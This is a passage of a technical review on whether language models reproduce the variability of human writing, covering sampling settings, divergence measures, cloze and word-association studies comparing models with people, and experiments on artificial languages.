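# Do language models reproduce the variability of human writing?

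## What it means for a model to vary as people do

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers adjust it until it predicts well how the passages in a very large collection of writing continue. Many people wrote that collection, and two people given the same half-finished passage seldom finish it in the same words. One might therefore expect the model's text to vary about as much as theirs does, and in the same ways. Researchers have tested this with guesses of single words, whole stories, conversational replies and survey answers.

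In this literature, human variability means the range of things different people write in the same context, and how often each occurs. A model is too narrow, or under-dispersed, when it repeats itself more often than different people repeat one another; the extreme form is called mode collapse. It is too spread out, or over-dispersed, when it gives probability to more alternatives than people use, including ill-formed ones. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) found both errors when it compared repeated samples from four text generators of that period with several human texts for each input. The translation and sentence-simplification models varied less than people did, and the story and dialogue models varied more.

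### Next-word prediction and sampling

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 entries. For any preceding text, the model computes a score for every token. A formula called the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to give probabilities that add up to one. The model's output is therefore a whole distribution, so Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, advises against the common phrase "predict the next best word". To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities at each step, so drawing one token at a time is exactly equivalent to drawing a whole text from the model's distribution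 over texts.

Two settings usually alter the distribution before a token is drawn. Temperature is a number, T, that divides every score. This is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, values above 1 flatten it, and T = 1 leaves it unchanged. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then p = 0.75 removes the third and rescales the others to 0.625 and 0.375.

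Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because the two obvious methods failed with GPT-2. Searching for the most probable continuation produced loops, one of them repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the unaltered probabilities produced incoherent text, which they attributed to a tail of tens of thousands of tokens that were each improbable but together carried too much probability. Even a small tail can do harm: if implausible tokens hold 3 percent of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a passage of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the mistake will affect everything generated after it.

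These settings affect any measurement of variety because they alter the trained model's probabilities before each word is chosen. According to Aboulalaâ, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use T = 1 by default in 2026, but the companies do not disclose the settings of their chat products. DeepSeek reports T = 0.6 for its web interface. At that temperature, even a model with perfectly human probabilities would produce too little variety, because probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would become about 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13. Some developers now allow no changes to these settings. For example, temperature and top-p are both fixed for kimi-k2.6, part of the Kimi family of Chinese models, according to its documentation.

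### Base models and assistants

Developers train a model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most data and produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the later refinement for a particular application post-training. For chat products, this means turning the model into an assistant. A base model continues an instruction as it would any other text, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, demonstrates with a small open model. It may therefore follow a request for a recipe with a second request, as a web page that lists requests might.

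Post-training has three main components. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-word training on chosen example answers. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers in which one was preferred; direct preference optimization (DPO), for instance, adjusts the model directly from these pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In practice, developers combine and repeat these methods. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an account of a current family of open models, describes a "mid-training" stage that continues the pretraining objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text, followed later by SFT. The small models then needed a brief preference stage because long training had left them prone to repetitive loops. The developers took the preference pairs from the models'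 own looping outputs.

*Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes the training stages by what they optimize. Pretraining and SFT both raise the probability of supplied text, while reinforcement learning raises the expected reward of the model's own outputs. A reward for single answers contains no term for how often people give each answer, so the mathematical reason to expect a model to match human frequencies, set out below, applies to pretraining but not to reinforcement learning. For SFT, it only gives reason to expect the frequencies of whoever wrote the example answers.

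### The target distribution and the writers behind it

Given a context c, such as the first half of a sentence, and a population, such as adult speakers of English, the target distribution p(u|c) is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the population would continue c with u. This distribution depends on the population, and Ilia and Aziz (2024) note in *Predict the Next Word* that one can assess a model against any population of interest, such as the intended audience of a product. Pretraining targets a rather odd population, the people who wrote the corpus, each weighted by the amount of their text in it. Forty volunteers who complete sentences for an experiment are not a sample of those people, and this alone may cause some mismatch between model and volunteers.

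Differences between people are already inside p(u|c). Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the target as a mixture:

p(u|c) = ∫ p(u|c,z) p(z|c) dz

Here z is the writer's unobserved state, including their identity, mood, beliefs and goals. The factor p(z|c) is the probability of each state given the context, and p(u|c,z) is the probability that a writer in that state would produce u. Sampling from the mixture means drawing a writer first and then that writer's words. Many states are plausible given a short context, and fewer given a long personal narrative.

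A toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates that next-word training can produce such a mixture without labels for the writers. Andreas generated an "encyclopedia" of 10,000 short documents. A third of its imaginary authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and a third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. After training, 31 percent of a small network's samples fitted the first kind of author, 33 percent the second, and 36 percent only the third. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. The samples contradicted one another, as the documents did, but most fitted one author's coherent beliefs. The experiment's closed world of three kinds of author is much simpler than the internet, and it leaves open whether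 models of real text get the proportions right.

The mixture also doesn't show how much of the variation is within each writer and how much is between writers. Suppose that half of all answers to a question about a favourite drink are "tea" and half are "coffee". Half of the people may always answer tea and the rest coffee, or everyone may answer tea half the time. Only repeated answers from the same people can distinguish these cases. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) attempted a separation of this kind for online posts, which it scored on 26 psychological dimensions, and found that between 72 and 74 percent of the variance lay within individual users. Those posts came from different situations, though, so the figure includes the effect of changing context and probably overstates how much a person varies when asked the same thing twice.

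Repeated runs on one prompt vary as different writers do only if the model has kept the mixture of writers it learned from. If training has narrowed it to a single voice, the runs show only the variation within that voice, which can be very small. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), responses hardly changed across temperatures from 0.0 to 2.0, with 20 samples per item, condition and temperature. Temperature reshapes the probabilities a model already has, so when nearly all of the probability is on one response, most samples return it. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measured the shortfall in variation for simulated survey respondents. Repeated answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to one description of a person had a variance of 0.098. Among real people, the variance not predicted by such a description was 0.808, about eight times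 as much.

### Why training might reproduce human frequencies

During pretraining, the loss for each token is −log q(u|c), where q(u|c) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over the continuations people write, this loss is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

−Σ p(u|c) log q(u|c) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable people are in this context and does not depend on the model. The KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(u|c) log [p(u|c)/q(u|c)], is the extra prediction loss from using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. It is zero only when the two distributions agree everywhere. Because H(p) is fixed, minimizing cross-entropy minimizes the KL divergence from the data to the model. If half of the writers continue with A, the model's expected loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of one half.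 A model that put all its probability on A would have an infinite loss as soon as somebody wrote B.

This is a strong reason to expect human variability from a base model, but it holds in an idealized limit. Kang and colleagues' conditions are representative data at sufficient scale and training that converges. The model also needs enough capacity to express the target distribution. One known obstacle is the softmax bottleneck, which Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) study in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. The network compresses the context into a vector with fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens and computes every token's score from that vector, so it cannot produce some distributions whatever its parameters. Even an enormous corpus can over-represent people who write a great deal online.

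The data condition fails in a way that matters for variability. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched a training corpus of 334 billion tokens for sequences from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the corpus was collected. The corpus lacked 5 percent of the two-token sequences and 98 percent of the ten-token sequences. Corpora have grown since then (some of the K2-Horizon models were trained on about 22 trillion tokens), but contexts often run to hundreds of tokens, and most of them still occur only once.

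A context that occurs only once in the corpus has a single continuation there, so it shows no variability. A model would minimize its loss on that context alone by giving probability 1 to what the author wrote. Any sensible spread in the model's prediction comes from other contexts. The network maps contexts with similar continuations to nearby vectors, so what it learns from one also affects its predictions for the others. A model therefore has to infer human variability by generalizing, and the theory does not guarantee that it generalizes correctly. Ilia and Aziz regard this lack of direct exposure to variability as the likely reason for the mismatches they found.

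### A worked example

Suppose people continue some context with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A narrow model gives C almost no probability. A spread-out model keeps A, B and C in the right proportions but gives a fifth of its probability to words nobody uses. The table gives the KL divergence, in natural logarithms, and the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. TVD equals the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

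| | A | B | C | Other words | TVD from people | KL from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow model | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Spread-out model | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The two models are about equally wrong by TVD, but the narrow one is nearly twice as bad by KL, almost entirely because it underrates C. C's term is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.01), or about 0.60, and the negative terms from overrating A and B reduce the total. If the model's probability for C drops to 0.001 and the difference goes to B, TVD rises only to 0.20 while KL doubles to 0.88. If it drops to zero, KL is infinite. By contrast, the spread-out model gives every human answer 80 percent of its proper probability, so its KL is ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 whether the leaked fifth goes to near-synonyms or to gibberish.

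So a model that cannot fit the data exactly gets a lower training loss by spreading out than by leaving something out. In *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) argue that standard training leads models to overestimate the probability of corrupted text as they cover rare data, and they propose a training objective based on TVD instead. The preference for spreading out depends on the direction of the divergence. If the roles of people and model are swapped, KL is 0.18 for the narrow model and infinite for the spread-out one. We would therefore expect a base model's errors to lean towards leakage, and severe narrowness would suggest a further cause.

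The two errors also differ in how easily sampling settings can repair them. If the leaked 0.2 is spread over twenty words at 0.01 each, top-p sampling with p = 0.8 removes all twenty and restores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 exactly. For the narrow model, a temperature of 5 raises C to 0.19 but leaves A and B almost equal, at 0.42 and 0.39. In a full vocabulary, a temperature that high would also make thousands of absurd tokens more likely. Top-p sampling works less well on real text than in this example, because human answers also have a long tail, and truncation removes rare but genuine continuations along with the junk.

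### Which differences count

Researchers can compare single words by exact match. Two stories almost never match exactly, so researchers comparing longer texts have to decide which differences matter. Giulianelli and colleagues trace human variation to differences in what people have to say and in how they say it.

The simplest kind of variation is in wording. In one study, ten translators rendered the English phrase "reacted cautiously" into German in six ways, whereas all ten samples from the translation model used the same phrase, *vorsichtig reagiert*. Grammar can also vary while the meaning stays the same, as when one person uses two sentences where another uses one. People can also vary in what they say, though sometimes they vary little. When a speaker in one dialogue announced a business call, the human replies all meant "go ahead" in different words. The dialogue model mostly produced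 long statements, some of them incoherent, so its content varied too much. Viewpoint can differ even when the wording is fixed, as when survey respondents disagree about which of the same answer options is right.

Different measures capture different kinds of variation. Giulianelli and colleagues measure lexical distance as the share of word sequences that two texts do not have in common, and measure syntactic distance the same way using sequences of grammatical categories. To compare meaning, most studies use embedding similarity, in which a second neural network turns each text into a vector. The similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

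Cosine similarities between embeddings are easy to misread. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, model responses to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, while responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, reached 0.70 to 0.72. A value of 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that ideas are repeated, since a shared topic, length and register account for much of it. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people's judgments of how alike two responses are also depend on features that embeddings of whole responses don't capture, particularly textual form.

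The effective number of alternatives summarizes a distribution as the exponential of its entropy. Three equally common answers give 3. In the worked example, the effective number is 2.8 for the people, 2.1 for the narrow model, and 6.8 for the spread-out model if its leak covers twenty words. The Vendi score applies the same idea to a table of pairwise similarities when there are no natural categories to count. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) uses it for sampled answers. On either measure, distributions with different shapes can have the same value, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. For example, a distribution with one answer at 0.87 and thirteen others at 0.01 each has the same effective number as the narrow model, despite its very different shape.

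### Why the yardstick has to be other people

Most collections of text hold one human answer per context, and scoring a model against single answers can favor one that varies less than people do. In the worked example, a model that always answered A would match a randomly chosen person 50 percent of the time, while a model with exactly the human probabilities would match only 38 percent (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Average log loss would rank these two correctly over enough contexts, but it combines the model's error with the unpredictability of people and does not show whether the model varied too little or too much. Measuring that requires several people's answers to the same context.

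Several answers are still a small sample, so two groups of people will differ by chance. Ilia and Aziz had about 40 people per context and split them into halves, using one as the target and the other as a stand-in for a perfect model. With the probabilities of the worked example, two groups of 20 drawn from the same population would differ by about 0.17 in TVD on average, close to the distance of either faulty model. The distance between a model and a human sample is therefore hard to interpret without the distance between two groups of people, measured the same way with samples of the same size.

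Judgments that a model repeats itself also need a human baseline, because repetition counts as narrowness only when it exceeds that of people. Schaeffer and colleagues observe that "homogeneous" has no meaning without such a baseline. Many models compare time to a river, but people have done so since Heraclitus, and people asked to complete "as busy as a" also give identical answers.

A human baseline is hard to collect. One writer who gives several answers may try to make them different, while independent writers may all give the same obvious answer. People may also have context that the model lacks. One story prompt in the data of Giulianelli and colleagues asked everyone to write within a shared world. The human writers could read each other's contributions and wrote similar stories, while the model, which could not see those contributions, wrote more varied ones. More recently, crowdsourced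 answers may also come from language models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small crowdsourced pilot on three prompts but declined to use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

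## Single words: people's guesses and associations against models'

Single words are the simplest case to test because two answers either match or don't. Psychologists have already collected many of the human answers needed for comparison. In a cloze task, they show many people the same unfinished text and ask each for one word. The share of people who give a word is its cloze probability, and together these probabilities estimate the target distribution for that context. Other tasks ask for the first word that a cue brings to mind, or for as many words as possible that begin with a given letter.

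### Next-word guesses in the Provo passages

The Provo Corpus contains 55 English passages of about 50 words each, from news, fiction and science writing. At each of 2,687 points in these passages, about 40 people guessed the next word from the text so far. In 2024, Ilia and Aziz compared these guesses with the predictions of three models that are now far behind the best. The smallest GPT-2, from 2019, and BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, were base models. The third was the ChatGPT of the time, which ran on GPT-3.5.

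Because people guess whole words but models produce tokens, Ilia and Aziz had GPT-2 continue each context by several tokens at its unaltered probabilities and kept only the first complete word. They repeated this a thousand times to estimate GPT-2's probability for each word. To save resources, they drew only 40 words per context from BLOOM and ChatGPT, using random subsets of 669 contexts for BLOOM and 500 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT needs an instruction, so they asked it for one plausible next word and repeated the request 40 times. Because the answers hardly varied, they also asked once for a list of 40 words.

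| Compared with people's guesses | Mean TVD |
|---|---|
| Other people's guesses | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on other Provo passages | 0.66 |
| GPT-2, temperature 0.5 | 0.61 |
| BLOOM | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT, asked 40 times | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, asked for a list of 40 | 0.82 |

The human figure is the distance between the answers of two halves of the people at each context, and much of it is sampling noise. If a population chose evenly among twenty words, two groups of 20 people drawn from it would differ by about 0.51 on average by chance alone. GPT-2's thousand samples add much less noise, so a perfect model with as many samples would have scored below 0.42. The gap of 0.22 between GPT-2 and people therefore probably understates GPT-2's error.

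To make the gap easier to interpret, Ilia and Aziz replaced GPT-2's distribution with a human one in a growing share of the contexts. They had to replace it in about 60 percent of contexts before the distances resembled those between two groups of people. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on other passages from the corpus did not help, which suggests that unfamiliar subject matter is not the main problem. This test is weak, though, because each round of training had only 30 short passages available.

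TVD does not show whether a model's answers are too narrow or too spread out, and ChatGPT's two figures reflect opposite errors. When asked 40 times, ChatGPT gave answers that were too narrow. When it listed 40 different words, the result was too spread out, because such a list gives every word a weight of 1/40, however strongly people prefer one of them. Ilia and Aziz attribute ChatGPT's poor result to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but ChatGPT also differed from GPT-2 in size, training data and prompt. Isolating the cause would require comparing successive training stages of the same model.

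### Why the usual calibration error misleads

Ilia and Aziz tested whether models are calibrated to human uncertainty, meaning that a model's probability for each next word equals the share of people who would give that word. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), is a weaker test. It groups predictions by the probability of the model's top word and compares that probability with how often the top word was right. For example, top words with a probability of 0.7 should be right 70 percent of the time.

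By this measure, GPT-2 did better than people. When the word that actually followed in the passage counted as the right answer, GPT-2's error was 0.02 and the human distribution's was 0.14. The measure gives absurd results if people's most common guess counts as the right answer instead. Suppose people choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model with exactly these probabilities would predict A with 50 percent confidence and be right every time, so its error would be 0.5. On this version of the test, the human distribution had an error of 0.60 in the Provo data, and GPT-2 had an error of 0.20. The human figure implies that the most common guess made up about 40 percent of answers on average.

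A model can be well calibrated against real text and still be too spread out. A weather forecaster who knows only that it rains on three days in ten can announce a 30 percent chance every morning and be perfectly calibrated, while one who looks at the sky would announce 90 percent on some mornings and 5 percent on others. A small model that makes poor use of context similarly spreads probability over words that a reader would rule out. Some of GPT-2's excess spread may therefore reflect poor use of context and have little to do with differences between people.

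GPT-2 came closest to people where the context nearly fixed the next word, for instance when a verb required a particular preposition. It did worst in loosely constrained contexts. In a regression across contexts, the distance between the two halves of the human sample was the best predictor of GPT-2's distance from people, while context length made no difference. This pattern is partly an artifact, since contexts with many plausible answers give noisier human samples, and noise raises every distance. Near-synonyms do not explain the result, because Ilia and Aziz found similar gaps when they grouped words by meaning or by part of speech.

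### Sentence endings and the spread of base models

A larger collection, by Peelle and colleagues, has at least 100 answers to each of 3,085 unfinished sentences. Psychologists wrote the sentences for experiments, so few are likely to occur in training data. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares these answers with the predictions of Pythia base models ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same data.

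Even the best of these models gave popular answers far too little probability, only about 0.25 for words that three in four people had given. The match was closer for near-unanimous answers and very rare ones. The shortfall may be even larger than reported, because Jacobs and Grobol used the probability of each answer's first token. This can only overstate the probability of the whole answer, since the token "h" that begins "hive" also begins many other words.

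They also rescaled the model's probabilities to add up to one over the answers people had given. Most answers still received too little probability, but the most popular ones now received about the right amount or slightly too much. This suggests that much of the probability missing from popular answers had gone to words nobody in the sample gave.

Some of that leakage may come from a difference between the tasks. People had to supply the final word of the sentence, according to *Large-scale cloze evaluation…* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same answers. A language model predicts whatever word might come next. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people most often answered "hive", "swarm" and "bee". The five most likely tokens for a small Pythia model included "new", which could come before "swarm" but not end the sentence.

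Entropy gives more direct evidence that these models' predictions are too spread out. In *Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?*, Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle (2026) computed entropy for people and models on a sample of the same sentences. On average, the entropy of GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, was 1.64 bits higher than people's, which corresponds to about three times as many effective alternatives. They counted only the model's 70 most likely tokens, so the full excess is probably larger. The training loss favors too much spread over too little.

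Larger Pythia models rank people's answers more accurately, though with diminishing returns, and the correlation between the models' rankings and people's stays below 0.5. Jacobs and Grobol also built a simple predictor from counts of sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia. The 70-million-parameter Pythia resembled it more (a correlation of 0.57) than the 2.8-billion-parameter model did (0.44). This fits the idea that small models spread their probability partly because they rely on the last few words rather than the meaning of the whole sentence. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the trend may change in models a thousand times larger.

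Lowering the temperature, the obvious remedy for excess spread, brought GPT-2 only from 0.64 to 0.61 on the Provo passages. One reason is that temperature doesn't change how a model ranks the possible words. Jacobs and colleagues found that people's most common answer was also the top prediction of a 160-million-parameter Pythia only 28 percent of the time. In the other cases, lowering the temperature favors a word that fewer people gave.

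### Whether guesses are a fair target

The number of people needed to measure human variability depends on the sentence. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the human answers, added them one at a time, and called the entropy stable once each further answer changed its average by less than 0.005 bits. Predictable English sentences, with an entropy below 1 bit, needed 21 answers on average, while sentences above 2.5 bits needed 67. Ninety percent of all sentences were stable by 81 answers. The Provo Corpus has about 40 guesses per context, which is too few for the unpredictable contexts where GPT-2 did worst.

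Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, object more generally that guessing tasks are a coarse measure of what people expect. Reading times offer a separate test, because people read predictable words faster. GPT-2's probabilities predicted reading times better than human guesses did on all four eye-tracking measures that Nair and Oh examined. This advantage disappeared when they re-estimated GPT-2's probabilities by drawing only as many words from it as there had been human guesses, roughly 40 to 90 per context. It also shrank when they merged words with similar meanings, and when they removed infrequent words.

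Readers' expectations may therefore include many words that are too improbable to turn up in a few dozen guesses. Some of the apparent leakage in a base model could match those expectations, and testing whether a model misjudges rare sentences requires a known target, such as an artificial language. But the limited number of guesses cannot explain the errors on popular answers. If only a quarter of the population favored a word, between 12 and 38 people in a sample of 100 would almost always give it, and practically never as many as 75.

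People also guess differently from how they write. Smith and Levy (2011), in *Cloze but no cigar*, had 134 students continue 300 four-word sentence openings, and looked up how the same openings continued in a trillion words of web text. Overall, the guesses were more spread out than the web continuations. "Role" followed "He played a key" 94 percent of the time in the web text, but made up 42 percent of the guesses. After "It usually takes the", 8 percent of students wrote "cake", which never came next in the web text. "Form" came next 34 percent of the time in the web text, but made up 1.5 percent of the guesses.

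A model that reproduced written text perfectly would therefore make narrower predictions than people's guesses. The predictions of Pythia and GPT-2 are broader than people's guesses, so the peculiarities of guessing don't explain their error. These models may be even further from written text than from guesses. However, that inference combines results from different sentences, and copied web pages inflate the counts of stock phrases.

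### Assistants that give the same word again and again

On cloze tasks, it is less clear whether models with post-training vary more or less than people. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate 100 people of different backgrounds completing a sentence, at a temperature of 1.5. They used two prompts and estimated the entropy of the answers both from the model's reported probabilities and from 100 sampled answers. For the English sentences, GPT-4o's average entropy ranged from 1.54 bits below people's to 1.06 bits above, depending on the prompt and the estimation method.

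Averages can also hide large errors in both directions. With a single prompt, GPT-4o's answers varied far too much on "The mother was against swearing, calling it a", where 86 percent of people answered "sin" but the model's most common answer accounted for only 23 percent. Its answers varied far too little on "The elite country club was luxurious and", where it answered "exclusive" 96 percent of the time, while people's most common answer, "expensive", accounted for 26 percent.

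The pattern is clearer in word associations, where a person reads a cue and gives the first word that comes to mind. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) tested three open models with assistant training on 490 cues, each of which about 100 people had answered. Each model was given every cue 100 times. People gave 38.4 different answers per cue on average. At a temperature of 1, Mistral 7B gave 14.5, Llama 3.1 8B gave 6.8 and Qwen2.5 32B gave 1.4. For "beach", people gave 30 different answers, with 47 percent of people saying "sand", while Qwen answered "sand" all 100 times.

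Qwen usually gave the answers that most people give, and seldom gave strange ones. Rodriguez and colleagues compare it to a single prototypical participant. They suggest that larger models behave more like this, but the three models come from different developers and differ in many ways besides size.

The gap remains in newer and larger assistants. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (Qiu, Brisebois and Sun, 2025) used a standard psychological test in which people have one minute to say as many words as they can that begin with F. The 106 participants produced 476 different words, 201 of which were each said by only one person. The researchers then prompted each model once per participant, stating that person's age, education and number of correct words.

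Stating the number of words matters because a longer list would contain more different words. Qiu and colleagues tested 34 models in 45 configurations and kept the 21 that reliably produced lists of the right length. The most varied, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226 different words over its 106 lists. GPT-5.2 produced between 139 and 158, depending on its reasoning setting, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced 73. People's most common word, "fun", appeared in only about a third of their lists, while the models' counts were more concentrated on a few words.

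The broadest and most recent comparison is Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (2026), which covers 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Parikh gave each model 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", and ran each prompt eight times at a requested temperature of 1. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the trees named, and "hammer" 95 percent of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of the total. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. The study has no human figures for that prompt, so it cannot show how much narrower the models' answers are than people's.

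Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 categories. The people had listed as many examples of each category as they could, and the comparison used only the first example each person gave. The most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the people's, and the models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The human answers came from American undergraduates in about 2004, and a broader population would probably have varied more. One of the two exceptions reflects this narrow sample. When asked for a country, 66 percent of the students named the United States, but the models named it only twice in 820 answers.

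The models' answers remain concentrated even without the requirement to answer in one word, with "oak" still coming first in 95 percent of replies. The concentration is also greater than word frequency alone would produce. A program that chose among the same answers in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text would give the models' favorite answer 12 percent of the time on average, but the models gave it 63 percent of the time. In open models with published checkpoints, Parikh found that the largest shift towards these shared answers occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

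Letting a model reason before it answers has mixed effects. Parikh tested 25 models with reasoning on and off, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on. In the F-word test, reasoning reduced the variety of words from Anthropic's models, but GPT-5.2 produced more distinct words at higher reasoning settings.

### What a higher temperature restores

The natural remedy for a model whose answers vary too little is to raise the temperature. Rodriguez and colleagues measured how many different answers this produced and how typical those answers were of people's. An answer's typicality score is the share of people who gave it, expressed in standard deviations above the average for human answers to that cue. The table shows the mean score over all answers, including repeats.

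| | Temperature | Different answers per cue | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

At a temperature of 2, Mistral nearly matched the number of different answers people gave, but its typicality fell to well under half of theirs. It gave popular human answers too rarely and too often gave words that few or no people had given. Across all the cues, it used 9,749 different words, compared with 9,175 for people. A model can therefore give about as many different answers as people do while its distribution of answers remains quite unlike theirs, which a count of distinct answers would not show.

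Changing the temperature hardly changed Qwen's answers, so its top answer must score far higher than the alternatives. If the best token's score is 20 points above the next, the best token is still about 22,000 times as likely at a temperature of 2.

Users of commercial models may not be able to adjust the temperature. Parikh repeated the census at a requested temperature of 0, which should have removed nearly all variation between runs. For 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, the variation did not change. Among the models that the setting did affect, several that had given the most unusual answers now gave conventional ones. WizardLM-2, an open model that had ranked among the most divergent, gave the most conventional answers at temperature 0. Its variety had come mostly from sampling less likely words, and its most likely answers were much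 the same as other models'.

### What pooling different models restores

Qiu and colleagues tested whether a group of different models might vary like a human population, even if each model behaves like one person. For each of the 106 participants, they randomly picked one of the lists of words beginning with F that about 30 model configurations had produced for that person. They repeated this for all participants 1,000 times. The pooled lists contained 179 different words on average and never more than 214, compared with 476 from the human participants and 226 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone.

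Pooling failed because the models used mostly the same words. For an average pair of models, 74 percent of the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one, and for pairs of Anthropic's models, 90 percent did. A word's probability in the pool is its average probability across the models, so pooling spreads out the answers only if the models' most common answers differ, and it cannot add a word that no model gives.

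Parikh's census supports the same conclusion with many more models. To exclude variation between runs, Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer in each of the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer made up 75 percent of the models' answers and 34 percent of the people's. The effective number of alternatives was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for people. Yet 92 percent of the models' answers matched one that at least one person gave, so the models gave acceptable answers from a small part of the human range.

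Models that don't give the most common answer tend to give the same alternative. When asked for a condiment, models that didn't name ketchup named mustard 91 percent of the time. Models also rarely give some answers that are common among people. "Orange" was the first fruit named by 14 percent of people, but it appeared only 3 times in 828 model answers. Asking for something unusual widened the range only slightly. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but 44 percent of all answers were durian and 34 percent were rambutan.

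## Rare sentences: models trained on artificial languages, and sampling rules

A few dozen guesses can show how often people choose a common next word. This method fails for whole sentences because people hardly ever produce the same sentence twice. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) compares a sentence about a pond in a Montreal park "filled to the brim with Diet Coke" with a string that begins "Certain nak indicate liberationing". Neither had probably ever occurred in English, so counting gives both a frequency of zero, although the first is clearly far more probable.

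Even a huge corpus lacks most long sequences, so more text doesn't solve this problem. Each missing sequence is improbable, but together they make up much of what people write.

Grammaticality isn't a reliable guide to probability either. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) cites a pair of sentences for which GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical one 146 trillion times the probability of the grammatical one. This may not be a mistake, since a common phrase with a grammatical error may occur more often than a grammatical sentence about something bizarre. We would need to know the true probability to tell whether the model's value is too high or too low.

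### A language with known probabilities

LeBrun and colleagues therefore replaced English with a language whose probabilities they could compute. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text, then sampled from it to produce the language to be learned. They used a sampling temperature of 0.85 to bring the language's entropy closer to that of natural language. Multiplying the model's token probabilities gives the exact probability of any string.

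New networks then had to learn the language from a million sampled sequences. Some were GPT-2 models and one was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text token by token and updates an internal memory. LeBrun and colleagues tested them on 500,000 fresh sequences and defined the error on a sequence x as

error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x)

where p_L is the true probability and p_M is the learner's. A negative error means that the learner gave the sequence too little probability. The GPT-2 learners had the same design as the model that produced the language, which should have made the task easier than learning English.

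The models still gave most of the test sequences too little probability. This is partly expected, because the average error over sequences from the language is exactly −KL(p_L‖p_M), which is negative for any imperfect learner. It is more informative that the shortfall grew more than proportionally as sequences became rarer. The shortfall was also larger in long sentences than adding up the average error per token would predict.

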